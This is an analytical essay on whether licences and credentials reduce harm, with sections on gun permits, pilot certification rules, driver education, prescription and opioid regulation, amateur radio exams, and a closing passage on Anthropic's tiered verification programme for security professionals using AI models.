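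Statistical methods common in this field often find effects that don't exist, according to simulations cited by Degli Esposti and colleagues. They regard synthetic controls as a partial solution because these rely less on assumptions about how quickly a law takes effect or how its effect changes over time. Researchers have also responded to critics by testing outcomes that the law shouldn't affect and by leaving out one comparison state at a time, as Doucette and colleagues did. These tests make a chance result less likely, but they can't rule out that another change in Connecticut or Missouri at about the same time caused the result.

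If permits save lives, it may be because they prevent or delay gun purchases rather than because they make owners more responsible. Applying takes time and effort, so some people who would have passed may never apply, leaving fewer guns in homes. RAND found that household gun ownership accounts for 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states, more than any other factor it examined, although Alaska and Colorado have much higher rates than states with similar levels of ownership. Most people who attempt suicide with a gun die, so keeping guns out of homes could prevent many deaths. Waiting for a permit could also prevent deaths by giving a suicidal crisis time to pass.

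To test this, researchers would need to know how many people permit laws stop from buying guns. RAND found no study that met its standards and showed that any of the 18 policies reduced gun industry outcomes, such as sales. Sales figures are also poor because researchers estimate them from federal background checks. Some permits exempt buyers from these checks, so the estimates miss their purchases and make the effect of permit laws harder to measure.

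If gun permits work by reducing the number of owners, then copying them for other tools with a scheme that approves nearly everyone who fills out a short form would lose most of the benefit.

### Deaths and responsibility

Permit laws most likely reduce gun deaths, and probably by more than background checks at the counter do, though nobody can say with confidence by how much. The best evidence is for the combined effect of police vetting, waiting and inconvenience, and there is little reason to think that training contributes much to the reduction.

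None of these studies measured blame or looked at who paid for the harm. A permit doesn't change its holder's legal guilt or gun companies' federal liability protection. It does shift the job of deciding who may have a gun. Where a permit replaces the background check at the counter, the police look into the buyer's past and the dealer mainly checks the permit.

The shooting of Tex Delana shows what licensing might change. His daughter bought the gun in Missouri in 2012, five years after the state abolished its permits. If the old law had still been in force and had covered her purchase, she would have needed police approval, and her mother could have warned the police instead of a shop manager. The police might still have approved her. The shop would then still have been answerable for what its manager knew, but it could have pointed to the police's approval, and the family would have had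 to ask whether the police, who are often harder to sue than a shop, had made the mistake.

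## Does certifying pilots reduce crashes?

Pilot certification relies much more on teaching than gun permits do, so it is a better test of whether making users competent reduces harm. To carry passengers in a small aeroplane, an American must log flight hours, pass a written knowledge test and a flight test, and meet a medical requirement. The evidence is stronger for some of these requirements than for others.

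### The tests that every pilot has passed

It is hard to measure whether the knowledge and flight tests reduce crashes, because almost everyone who flies legally has passed both. The closest thing to an untested group is ultralight pilots, who can fly their tiny single-seat aircraft in the United States without a certificate. But there is no reliable count of their flight hours or crashes.

Pilots' mistakes contributed to about 70% of crashes in non-commercial aeroplanes in 2023, according to AVweb's *GA Accident Rates Fall, Flights Increase*. That suggests competence matters, since a test could do little if most crashes came from engine failures. It also means certified pilots make many serious mistakes.

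Most people would take flying lessons even if no law required them, because a pilot who can't land is likely to die trying. The legal requirement matters for people who would otherwise take too few lessons, and no study has measured how many such people there are or how many crashes they would cause.

### The medical check

The medical check is easier to study because the United States relaxed it. Recreational pilots used to need at least a third-class medical certificate, the lowest of three grades, from an examiner chosen by the FAA. Since May 2017 many of them have been able to use BasicMed instead, which requires them to see an ordinary doctor and take an online course, and doesn't allow them to fly for pay.

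Mills and Greenhaw (2021), in *Estimated Accident Risk for BasicMed vs. Medically Certified U.S. Pilots*, compared the two groups for the FAA from May 2017 to the end of 2019. The third-class figures come from 110,400 medical examinations of 95,305 pilots.

| | BasicMed | Third-class certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 28,904 | 95,305 |
| Median age | 67 | 57 |
| Accidents | 190 | 486 |
| Fatal accidents | 41 | 95 |
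| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Neither difference in rates was statistically significant. After adjusting for age, experience and time spent flying, Mills and Greenhaw found that the odds of an accident were 9% higher under BasicMed, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% lower to 30% higher. They warned against concluding that no difference exists.

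The rates also depend on uncertain estimates of flight hours. Mills and Greenhaw based theirs on what pilots had reported at their last FAA examinations, which for BasicMed pilots were typically four years old by the end of 2019. If those pilots had since cut their flying by a quarter, their true rate would be about 9.8 accidents per 100,000 hours rather than 7.3. In *Determining if there is a medical vs. human factors/experience risk tradeoff*, Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023) assumed instead that BasicMed pilots fly as much as active third-class pilots of the same age. On that assumption, BasicMed pilots had 3.1 mishaps caused by human factors per 100,000 hours, compared with 5.2 for third-class pilots.

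Illness rarely causes crashes among either BasicMed or third-class pilots. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas counted 2 medically caused mishaps and 212 caused by human factors among BasicMed pilots, compared with 15 and 2,128 among third-class pilots. The medical numbers may be low partly because FAA examiners had already grounded the sickest pilots. BasicMed pilots had been screened too, and those who crashed had typically had their last FAA examination only 2.9 years earlier.

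BasicMed pilots are in worse health than pilots with third-class medical certificates. *Assessing Mortality Between the BasicMed Population and Third-Class Medically Certificated Pilots* (Norris, Skaggs and Chidester, 2022) followed 29,248 pilots from each group. After adjustment for age and earlier medical waivers, BasicMed pilots were 53% more likely to die of a medical cause. They were three times as likely to die of a condition that incapacitates people suddenly.

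These deaths could have happened anywhere, and few people have a heart attack while flying. AOPA, the pilots' association, which lobbied for BasicMed, counted 10 fatal US accidents caused mainly by medical incapacitation from 2017 to 2019. Pilots flew more than 76 million hours in that time, so the rate was about 0.013 per 100,000 hours. Tripling it would raise a fatal accident rate of 1.4 by less than 0.03, or roughly 2%. Mills and Greenhaw could not have detected an effect that small, because their estimate for fatal accidents was compatible with anything from 28% lower odds to 55% higher.

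The FAA's report to Congress in March 2023 found no difference in accident risk between the two groups. Nor did it find a difference in how often accidents were fatal or in the autopsies of pilots who died, according to AOPA's *FAA report validates BasicMed safety*. The report adds little to the 2021 study because it covers the same three years. It also refers to a "potentially elevated risk of incapacitation", according to AVweb's *FAA Report Says BasicMed Hasn’t Raised Accident Risk*.

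BasicMed requires pilots to have a valid driving licence and an examination by a state-licensed physician. In 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Transportation found that the FAA had no effective way to confirm either, though more than 55,000 pilots had registered (DOT OIG (2020)). The FAA promised better checks by July 2021, according to AVweb's *OIG Says BasicMed Needs Work*. The accident figures come from before that date, when BasicMed relied largely on pilots' own statements that they qualified.

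Swapping a strict medical check for a light one probably made little difference to crashes in small aircraft over three years. Nobody has tested what would happen if pilots had never faced the strict check, and that gap will matter more as people who last saw an FAA examiner long ago grow older. In November 2024 the FAA (2024), as Congress required, raised BasicMed's limits from 6,000 pounds and five passengers to 12,500 pounds and six passengers. The accident studies don't cover the larger aircraft.

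### Pilots with less training

Since 2004 Americans have been able to earn a sport pilot certificate with as little as 20 hours of flight time, half the usual minimum for a private pilot. Sport pilots may fly only light, simple aircraft and don't need a medical certificate.

Norris and Skaggs (2023), in *Exploring the Safety of Sport Pilots*, matched 2,585 people who became sport pilots between 2012 and 2021 with 2,585 who became private pilots in the same months. By the start of 2023, 113 sport pilots (4.37%) had been in an accident, compared with 40 private pilots (1.55%). The sport pilots were older, with a median age of 50 compared with 35. After adjusting for age, Norris and Skaggs estimated that the sport pilots' accident risk was 1.8 times that of the private pilots (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7).

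The study can't establish that the private pilots' extra training explains the adjusted difference, chiefly because it has no data on flight hours. If the sport pilots flew 45 hours a year and the private pilots 25, the difference would disappear. Some such gap is plausible because Norris and Skaggs chose private pilots who had no higher certificate, which probably left out the keenest, who went on to earn commercial certificates.

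The two groups also flew different aircraft. Mills and DeJohn (2016), in *Personal Flying Accident Rates of Selected Light Sport Aircraft*, found 29.8 accidents per 100,000 hours of personal flying in light sport aircraft and 12.7 in other small aircraft. That difference could reflect the aircraft or the pilots, since many people who fly light sport aircraft hold sport certificates. But Norris and Skaggs found the largest gap in accidents caused by the aircraft itself, where sport pilots had 2.8 times the risk, compared with 1.8 times for accidents caused by people. Twenty more hours of lessons would not prevent an engine failure, though they might help a pilot land safely after one.

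The missing medical check is a third possible explanation, but the study gives reason to doubt it. Among the 499 sport pilots who had held a medical certificate at some point, 3.8% had accidents, compared with 4.5% of those who had never held one. That difference could easily be due to chance, and both rates are far above the private pilots' 1.55%. Investigators listed a medical factor in only five of the sport pilots' 113 accidents.

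Sport pilots' accidents were less likely to be fatal than private pilots', perhaps because light aircraft fly slowly. Even so, 21 sport pilots had fatal accidents, compared with 11 private pilots. The study justifies concern about sport pilots, but it can't show whether the FAA should require more lessons, better aircraft or a doctor's visit.

### The 1,500-hour rule

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed, killing 50 people. Investigators blamed the captain's response to a stall warning. Congress then required first officers, the second-in-command pilots at US airlines, to hold the same airline transport pilot certificate as captains. The certificate normally requires 1,500 flight hours. Before the rule took effect in August 2013, airlines could hire first officers with about 250. Graduates of approved degree programmes can qualify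 with 1,000 or 1,250 hours, and military pilots with 750.

Both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 flight hours when they crashed. The captain had 3,379 and already held the higher certificate, and the first officer had 2,244. She had fewer than 1,500 when Colgan hired her in January 2008, so the rule would have delayed her start but would not have barred her from flying an airliner on the night of the crash.

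The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, credits the 1,500-hour rule with improving airline safety. Perkinson (2026) notes in *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety*, an article in the union's series on its own successes, that nearly 1,100 people died in US airline accidents in the twenty years before the law. Between 2010 and 2024, the fatality rate fell by 99.8%.

The timing of the improvement doesn't fit the rule well. Airlines could still hire low-hour first officers until August 2013, so more than three years of the improvement came before the rule took effect. The same law also brought training in recovering from stalls, limits on pilots' working hours, better records on pilots and formal safety management at airlines. Any of these could have saved lives. Ending the period in 2024 also leaves out the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter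 near Washington, which killed 67 people. That collision is weak evidence about first officers' experience, but so are some of the crashes before 2010.

Evidence against the rule is weak too. Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues examined 50 major airline accidents from 1991 to 2010 in *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*. Only two of the first officers had fewer than 1,500 flight hours, and investigators didn't blame the pilots in either case. Boss and colleagues concluded that this didn't support the rule.

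Boss and colleagues' conclusion depends on the share of all first officers who had so few hours, which they didn't know. If the share was 4%, we would expect two in fifty if hours made no difference. If it was 1%, low-hour first officers were in four times as many accidents as their share would predict, though with only two cases that could be luck. They thought it highly likely that airlines employed few such pilots. Their method also counts the Colgan first officer as experienced, because it uses hours at the time of the crash rather than at hiring.

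Another approach is to study how pilots perform. *Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2017) compared the training records of pilots whom regional airlines hired before and after the rule took effect.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average flight hours when hired | 1,597 | 3,071 |
| Completed airline training | 93% | 84% |
| Average extra training sessions needed | 0.52 | 1.20 |

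After the rule took effect, new pilots arrived with almost twice as much experience but did worse than earlier new pilots. Pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours did better than those with more, and Smith and colleagues concluded that the rule had not made passengers safer.

The result has other possible explanations. Airlines were struggling to find pilots, so they may have accepted weaker applicants. After the rule, new first officers with fewer than 1,500 hours had all qualified for an exception, and most were military pilots or recent graduates of structured flying courses. Their results could reflect good schooling or careful selection. Smith and colleagues measured how easily people get through airline training and inferred safety from that. Several of them also work at universities whose flying programmes would benefit from a finding that graduates need fewer hours.

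An Australian study, reported in *A Measure of Time* (Werfelman, 2012), came closer to real airline work. Trained observers sat in the cockpit on 287 ordinary airline flights and found that first officers with 1,500 hours or fewer flew their approaches as well as those with more. The low-hour pilots turned off the autopilot lower, at 655 feet on average compared with 1,168. Crews that paired a low-hour captain with a low-hour first officer scored worse on cooperation. But nothing went badly wrong on any of these flights, and experience may matter most when something does.

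The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body that published Werfelman's article, thinks flight hours are the wrong measure. It wants pilots to demonstrate particular skills, many of them in simulators, and argues that time in the air does not guarantee they will learn them (FLYING's *Flight Safety Foundation Calls for Sweeping Changes to Pilot Training*). The union replied that the foundation had left out the fall in deaths. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told senators in December 2025 that he supports the rule alongside structured training. In 2022, when he ran Republic Airways, the airline asked the FAA to let graduates of its academy qualify with 750 hours, and the FAA refused.

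The foundation has the stronger argument about what hours measure. A pilot learns less from a thousand hours circling one airfield in good weather than from a few dozen hours practicing well-designed emergencies. But nobody has tested the foundation's preferred system against the current one, and fatal airline crashes are so rare that a fair test would take decades. The current system may also cause harm outside the airlines, because new pilots now build up hours in small aircraft, which crash far more often than airliners.

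### What driving lessons and driving limits do

People choose whether to become pilots and which certificate to get, so comparing pilots by certificate mixes the effect of the certificate with differences between the people who seek it. A study of driver education avoided this problem by assigning students at random. In the late 1970s, researchers in DeKalb County, Georgia, assigned about 16,000 high school students to an intensive driving course of around 70 hours, a short course that taught little more than how to pass the licence test, or no school course at all.

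The original evaluation, by Stock and colleagues (1983), found that students who took a course and went on to drive had slightly fewer crashes at first, but the advantage soon faded. Lund, Williams and Zador (1986) compared everyone assigned to the intensive course with everyone assigned to no course, whether or not they drove. Students assigned to the intensive course got their licences sooner and, as a group, were more likely to crash.

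Both results can be true. Suppose 1,000 students take a course, 800 of them soon get a licence, and 10% of those drivers crash, causing 80 crashes. Of another 1,000 students who don't take the course, only 700 get a licence, and 11% of them crash, causing 77. The course made each driver safer but led to three more crashes because more students were driving. The same could happen with any credential that leads more people to use a dangerous tool.

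Driver education can look more effective in studies without random assignment. In Nebraska, Shell and colleagues (2015) found that teenagers who took driver education crashed less than those who only logged supervised practice. But the students and their parents chose the course, and more cautious families may be more likely to choose it.

Under graduated licensing, new drivers first drive under supervision for some months, then may drive alone but not late at night or with several young passengers, and only later get a full licence. Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) reviewed 34 evaluations of such schemes and found that crashes per head of population among 16-year-olds typically fell by about 15% in the first year. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) found that US states with strong versions of these schemes had 26% fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers.

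Masten and colleagues also found 12% more fatal crashes involving 18-year-old drivers in those states. Some teenagers may have waited to drive until 18, when the restrictions no longer applied in many states, and then started with little practice. Others may have had less driving experience by that age. The laws were not randomly assigned, but so many states adopted them that the evidence is much broader than for gun permits.

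Limits on driving have a better record than lessons for teenage drivers, partly because limits reduce the amount of risky driving, while a course can increase it. But limits that only postpone the dangerous first months don't make an 18-year-old safer.

Pilots already face similar limits. A student may fly alone only with an instructor's approval and may not carry passengers, and a private pilot needs a further qualification to fly in cloud. The 1,500-hour rule is partly a limit too, since it keeps new pilots out of airliners while they practise elsewhere. Evidence from driving suggests that these restrictions may do as much for safety as the tests do, but no one has separated their effects in aviation. The restrictions also depend on pilots following them, and some of the deadliest accidents in small aircraft still happen when pilots flying by sight continue into cloud.

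### Crashes and responsibility

Certification as a whole very likely prevents crashes, because flying takes skills that nobody has without training. The evidence for its individual requirements is much weaker. Relaxing the medical check has had no visible effect on crashes so far, and sport pilots' worse safety record has several possible causes. The main evidence for the 1,500-hour rule is a fall in deaths that began before the rule took effect.

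None of these studies measured blame, but each reform changed who makes certain judgments. BasicMed lets many pilots decide with an ordinary doctor, instead of an official examiner, whether they are fit to fly. Norris and colleagues noted that the risk of incapacitation now depends on pilots seeking regular care. A pilot who ignores chest pains and flies anyway is at least as much to blame as before, and crash victims have even less of an official decision to challenge.

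Under the 1,500-hour rule, airlines can no longer decide that a talented pilot with 600 hours is ready. Pilots now bear most of the cost of gaining experience before an airline hires them. But an airline that puts a badly trained crew in the air is still liable for the result, and the pilot in command is still directly responsible for the flight, regardless of experience.

Raising the standard for pilots can also make a crash look like the pilots' failure, as happened early on with the 737 MAX. After the Colgan crash, Congress avoided the worst of this by also placing new duties on airlines in the law that raised pilots' required hours. In public debate since then, however, the hours rule has received most of the credit.

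## Do pharmacist and amateur-radio licences prevent harm?

Pharmacists train for years, and a single mistake can kill a patient. A radio amateur can pass the entry exam after a few weekends of study and rarely does anything worse than interfere with other people's transmissions. Both licences are hard to evaluate. No American state lets unlicensed people run a pharmacy, so researchers can't compare licensed pharmacists with unlicensed ones. Instead, they have mostly studied the rules that decide which drugs need a prescription and what doctors must check before writing one.

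### Prescription requirements and poisonings

*The Health Effects of Mandatory Prescriptions* (1987), by the economist Sam Peltzman, examines whether countries that enforce prescription rules have fewer drug deaths. He summarised it for general readers in *By Prescription Only ... or Occasionally?* The study compares two groups of middle-income places in the 1970s. Nine, including Argentina, Spain and Japan, made customers show a prescription. In thirteen others, including Chile, Mexico and Thailand, pharmacies in practice sold most drugs without one.

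Deaths from infectious disease were about four times as common in countries with lax enforcement of prescription rules, but Peltzman found no significant difference once he allowed for income. Poisoning death rates were about equal in the two groups. The countries with strict enforcement were richer, and richer countries usually have fewer poisonings, so he concluded that strict enforcement raised poisoning deaths by 50 to 100%.

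That estimate depends heavily on the adjustment for income. If both groups had 15 poisoning deaths per million people, but the model predicted only 10 for the strict group based on its income, the method would attribute the other five to the prescription rule, a rise of 50%. The estimated rise shrinks or disappears if income matters less than the model assumed, or if richer countries recorded poisonings more completely.

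Peltzman's explanation is more useful than his estimate. He argued that people who would have treated themselves with a mild drug went to a doctor, who gave them a stronger one. He calculated that enforcement raised consumption of the stronger drugs by more than half. Driving lessons in Georgia had a similar side effect, putting more teenagers on the road. But a prescription rule can also reduce the use of a drug. After France began to require prescriptions for codeine in July 2017, consumption of the newly restricted products fell by more than half.

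### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, is also used to make methamphetamine at home. Oregon began requiring a prescription for it in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010. Safety News Alert's *Would prescription-only pseudoephedrine cut down on meth use?* gives the number of lab incidents each state recorded.

| State | Before the rule | Year the rule began | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
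| Oregon | 632 (2004), 232 (2005) | 67 (2006) | 11 |
| Mississippi | 960 (2009) | 937 (2010) | 321 |

The Oregon figures give little support to the 2013 judgement by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that the prescription rules appeared to have contributed to these falls. Nearly two-thirds of the total fall came before 2006. From 2005 to 2011 Oregon's count dropped by 95%, but Drug Store News, a trade publication, quoted GAO's finding that neighbouring Washington's dropped by 94% and California's by 76% without a prescription rule.

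Mississippi's count of meth labs fell by two-thirds in a single year, which is better evidence. But counts also fell in every neighbouring state except Tennessee, and cuts in federal money for cleaning up labs may have given police less reason to report them.

Fewer labs mean fewer fires and burns, but not necessarily fewer users, because Mexican traffickers kept the market supplied. Oregon's police still considered methamphetamine the state's greatest drug threat, according to CHPA (2012), a trade association for makers of non-prescription medicines, which was describing a study it had paid for.

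### Checking the patient's record

Every US state now has a database of prescriptions for controlled drugs, so that a doctor or pharmacist can see whether a patient has been collecting opioids from several prescribers. Many states also require prescribers to check it.

Prescription drug monitoring databases seem to reduce prescribing more reliably than they reduce deaths. *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Prescription Opioid–Related Outcomes in the United States* (Puac-Polanco, Chihuri and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 29 studies. Of the 16 that looked at prescribing, 11 found a fall, but only four of the eight that looked at deaths did, though the results were better where checking the database was mandatory.

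Later evidence on mandatory checks is less encouraging. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Laws* (Joshi, Jent and colleagues, 2025) covers overdose deaths in 1,340 counties from 2013 to 2020, while the number of states with a mandate grew from two to thirty-six. The table shows the change in death rates associated with a mandate.

| Cause of death | Everyone | White | Black | Hispanic |
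|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any drug | +11% | +10% | +11% | +24% |
| Any opioid | +15% | +14% | +23% | +32% |
| Oxycodone and similar opioids | −2% | −4% | +11% | +14% |

The two falls in the bottom row are small enough to be chance. People who could no longer get pills may have turned to heroin and fentanyl, which are deadlier. Alternatively, states may have passed mandates when their overdose problem was already getting worse. The statistical model allowed for each county's own trend but could not fully separate these explanations.

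A mandate may also have no effect. *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events* examined 597,455 operations on patients aged 65 or over. In the 21 states that introduced mandates, opioid prescribing, overdoses and other bad outcomes did not change compared with states that had none. Few older surgical patients collect pills to sell, so checks on this group would find little.

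Shutting down the worst suppliers has a better record. In *Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis*, Donahoe compared counties from 2006 to 2014 and found that shutting down prescribers, dispensers and distributors who supplied opioids improperly greatly reduced both supply and deaths. In Joshi and colleagues' model, states that regulated pain clinics and punished violations had 15% fewer overdose deaths. A few offenders supplied a great many pills, and revoking their right to do so created no extra work for honest doctors. Donahoe's study period ended before fentanyl took over the market, so the same closures might save fewer lives now.

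Nearly all of this research concerns doctors. The most direct test of pharmacists came in 2016, when *Chicago Tribune* reporters took prescriptions for pairs of drugs that are dangerous together to 255 pharmacies. Just over half sold both drugs without a warning. The pharmacists had learned about such interactions to get their licences, but many were working fast, and an exam can't test how carefully someone will work when busy.

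### The opioid crisis

Working fast was also central to the government's case against the big pharmacy chains. Licensed doctors prescribed, and licensed pharmacists dispensed, many of the opioids that Americans misused. Some of the doctors ran "pill mills", clinics that sold prescriptions to almost anyone.

In 2024 the US Justice Department sued CVS, alleging that the company had filled prescriptions from known pill mills and that thin staffing and performance targets led pharmacists to rush through orders without checking them (Richer, 2026, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*). Walgreens faced a similar complaint about pressure to work quickly (Los Angeles Times, 2025, *Walgreens agrees to pay at least $300 million in opioid settlement*).

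The Walmart case shows most clearly how a chain could undermine its own pharmacists' refusals. Walmart's pharmacists had sent its head office thousands of "refusal-to-fill" forms naming suspicious doctors. The government alleged that the compliance team did not act on the forms and let other stores keep filling the same doctors' prescriptions. One director wrote in an email that "driving sales and patient awareness" was a far better use of managers' time, according to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration's *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026).

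The chains replied that their pharmacists had filled valid prescriptions from licensed doctors. When Walmart sued the government in October 2020 to head off the case, it said that nearly 70% of the doctors whose prescriptions were in dispute still held the DEA registrations required to prescribe controlled drugs. CVS complained that the government was holding pharmacists to "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards".

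This defence has some merit. A pharmacist looking at a single prescription could hardly be sure that a doctor was a criminal if the DEA, with its investigators and national data, had not withdrawn the doctor's registration. But pharmacists have their own "corresponding responsibility" to refuse sham prescriptions, so a doctor's licence was never supposed to be enough to show that a prescription was legitimate. The defence is weakest for a chain with forms from its own staff in its files, because it had already been warned, like the gun shop manager who had heard from Janet Delana.

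| Case | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Two Ohio counties against CVS, Walgreens and Walmart | Appeal court cancelled a $650 million award | January 2025 |
| Justice Department against Walgreens | Settled for $300 million to $350 million | April 2025 |
| Sixteen Florida hospitals against the three chains | Judge ruled for the chains | May 2026 |
| Justice Department against Walmart | Settled for $50 million | August 2026 |
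| Justice Department against CVS | Settled for $315 million | October 2026 |

In the Ohio case, a federal jury had found that the pharmacy chains created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. In December 2024, the Supreme Court of Ohio ruled that state lawmakers had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products, as Court News Ohio's *Public Nuisance Lawsuits Cannot Be Pursued Against Pharmacies Selling Prescription Opioids* explains. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit (2025) then had to cancel the award.

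The Florida hospitals wanted the chains to pay for treating opioid patients, including $528 million in unpaid bills. Their first trial ended with a deadlocked jury. The judge then ruled that the hospitals' losses were too indirect for the state's racketeering law, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CVS, Walgreens and Walmart defeat opioid lawsuit brought by Florida hospitals*. Neither ruling cleared the chains of carelessness, and the two settlements in 2026 included no finding or admission that the chains had broken the law.

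Companies paid for most of this harm, and individual pharmacists paid very little. Some owners of small pharmacies went to prison. In the cases against the chains, the government alleged that pharmacists had knowingly filled bad prescriptions, but it collected the money from their employers. This is the reverse of Elish's crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for the organisation. The refusal forms probably helped the pharmacists, because they showed that some had tried to do their job.

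Drug makers and wholesalers paid more than the pharmacies. Richer notes that companies have agreed to pay US governments over $50 billion in the past decade. The three pharmacy chains settled with states and local governments in 2022 for about $13.8 billion of this. The three largest wholesalers and the drug maker Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $26 billion. Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin, and its owners, the Sackler family, agreed to pay up to $7.4 billion. These sums reflect bargaining power and ability to pay as well as fault, since juries seldom got to divide the blame.

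The licensing system also gave the government a quicker remedy than a lawsuit. In 2012 the DEA revoked the registrations of two CVS stores in Sanford, Florida, so they could no longer dispense controlled drugs, according to its *United States Reaches $22 Million Settlement Agreement With CVS* (2015). Revoking the registrations of a whole national chain would have left millions of patients without a pharmacy, which may be why the government negotiated with the companies instead.

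### Does licensing improve work in other occupations?

Most economists who have studied licensed trades have found that licensing has little effect on quality. The White House's *Occupational Licensing* (2015), a review for policymakers, found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of the twelve studies it examined, and that licensing usually raised prices.

In 2000, Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits. Recruits from states with tougher exams for dentists had no healthier teeth, though dentists in those states charged more. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Chiara Farronato and colleagues found that customers in an online market for home repairs paid attention to reviews and prices but hardly noticed whether a tradesman held a licence. Stricter state rules did not make customers more satisfied.

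Strict licensing can do harm by making professionals scarce. Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston reported in 1981 that states with tougher licensing had fewer electricians, and that places with fewer electricians had more accidental electrocutions, perhaps because people did their own wiring. Electrocutions are rare and states differ in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

The case for licensing starts from the customer's ignorance. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1963 that patients can't judge medical care well even after they have received it, so market pressure on providers is weak. Hayne Leland argued in 1979 that if customers can't tell good providers from bad, they will pay only an average price, and the best providers will leave. A minimum standard can stop this decline in quality.

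The best evidence for licensing comes from a time when some practitioners were barely trained. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues compared American states and cities that began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that requiring a licence cut maternal deaths by 6 to 7%.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Most of the discouraging studies compared strict licensing with slightly less strict licensing, among people who were all fairly competent. The midwife study compared a basic standard with none. A first requirement that excludes dangerous practitioners may save lives, while adding to an already long list of requirements mostly raises prices. Customer satisfaction is also a poor measure of rare disasters, which pharmacists' licences exist largely to prevent.

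### The radio exam

An American who wants to transmit on the amateur bands must pass at least the Technician exam, which has 35 questions and a pass mark of 26. The questions come from a public list of about 400, printed with the answers. Somebody who memorised three-quarters of the list and guessed the rest would score about 28 on average, so passing shows some effort but doesn't prove understanding.

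Licensed amateurs run the amateur-radio exam. At least three volunteer examiners, accredited by a coordinating organisation, must supervise each session, and they may not test their close relatives. Congress allowed this in 1982 to save the FCC money. The examiners have an interest in keeping the bands orderly, because they use them too, and in recruiting newcomers to their hobby.

Nobody has carried out a controlled study of whether this licence reduces interference. Three changes offer rough tests.

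### Morse code, citizens band and recent enforcement

Until 2007 amateurs had to pass a Morse code test before they could use most of the long-distance frequencies. The FCC dropped the test that February, having decided that skill in Morse was a poor guide to who would be a good operator. The number of licences then grew from roughly 655,000 to 750,000 in a decade. If the effort of learning Morse had been keeping careless people off the air, complaints per licence should have risen afterwards.

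No one has published that comparison. The FCC's enforcement figures can't replace it, because the agency decided in 2015 to close 11 of its 24 field offices, so a drop in penalties could mean that fewer inspectors were listening. Many other countries dropped their Morse tests at different times from 2003 onwards, so a researcher with access to complaint records could still do a proper study.

Citizens band, or CB, is a short-range radio service that truck drivers made famous in the 1970s. It once required a licence and a call sign but no exam. Millions of people bought sets, and many either never applied for a licence or used nicknames on the air instead of their call signs. The FCC ended individual licences in April 1983, using a power it gained from the 1982 law that also created the volunteer examiners.

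CB radio users needed a licence until 1983, yet illegal amplifiers, rude language and interference with neighbours' televisions were common. This suggests that a credential nobody checks does very little. It doesn't show what would have happened if the FCC had enforced the rule. CB's popularity was also already fading by 1983, so a quieter band afterwards wouldn't show the effect of dropping the licence.

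Amateur radio uses frequencies close to those of CB radio and has a better reputation for order. The exam may deserve some of the credit, but people willing to study for a hobby probably differ from people who just buy a CB radio. Amateurs also police themselves. Since 2020, volunteer monitors trained by the American Radio Relay League, the national association, have listened for violations and passed evidence to the FCC, which can send a warning letter to the address on the licence.

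Call signs help most with people who break rules by mistake. Somebody who gives his call sign while transmitting outside his permitted frequencies is easy to find and correct, but deliberate offenders leave it out. In July 2021 Jason Frawley, a licensed amateur in Idaho, transmitted on a frequency that the US Forest Service was using to fight a wildfire, calling himself "comm tech". A fire supervisor found him by driving to the airstrip he had said he was transmitting from, and in 2022 the FCC proposed a fine of $34,000. Frawley must have known the rules to get his licence, but the licence didn't stop him or identify him.

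### What each licence changed

Prescription rules and pharmacists probably prevent many errors and some misuse, though the evidence for any particular rule is mixed. Strict checks on prescribers may have pushed some people towards deadlier drugs. Withdrawing credentials from the worst suppliers has the strongest record. The pharmacist's duty to refuse spread responsibility to the pharmacy chains by giving the government a legal basis for suing them, but doctors and drug makers remained answerable for what they had done.

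Nobody knows whether amateur-radio licences prevent harm. Ordinary interference does little harm, so it may justify no more than a cheap exam and a call sign. The licence does make its holder answerable for the station. Citizens band (CB) users, by contrast, were so hard to trace that in 1978, while CB still formally required a licence, the FCC banned the sale of ready-made amplifiers that worked on nearby frequencies, which put part of the burden on manufacturers. The ban also stopped amateurs from buying these amplifiers, although they could lawfully use them.

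## What can a credential verify about an AI user?

An amateur radio call sign gives the FCC a name and an address, and the exam is evidence that the holder once knew the rules. AI companies that loosen safeguards for checked users also need to know whether a customer works in computer security, and whether the owner of a system has agreed to let the customer attack it. They can check some of this against documents. For the rest, they take the customer's word or wait to see what the customer does.

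### Anthropic's three tiers

Paying customers can use Anthropic's ordinary models to review code and fix known flaws. The Cyber Verification Program is for people whose work the models' safeguards block, such as penetration testers, who break into a client's systems with permission to find weak points. A "red team" is a group that does this as its main job. Anthropic divides the programme as follows.

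| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations; one person for individuals | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
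| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

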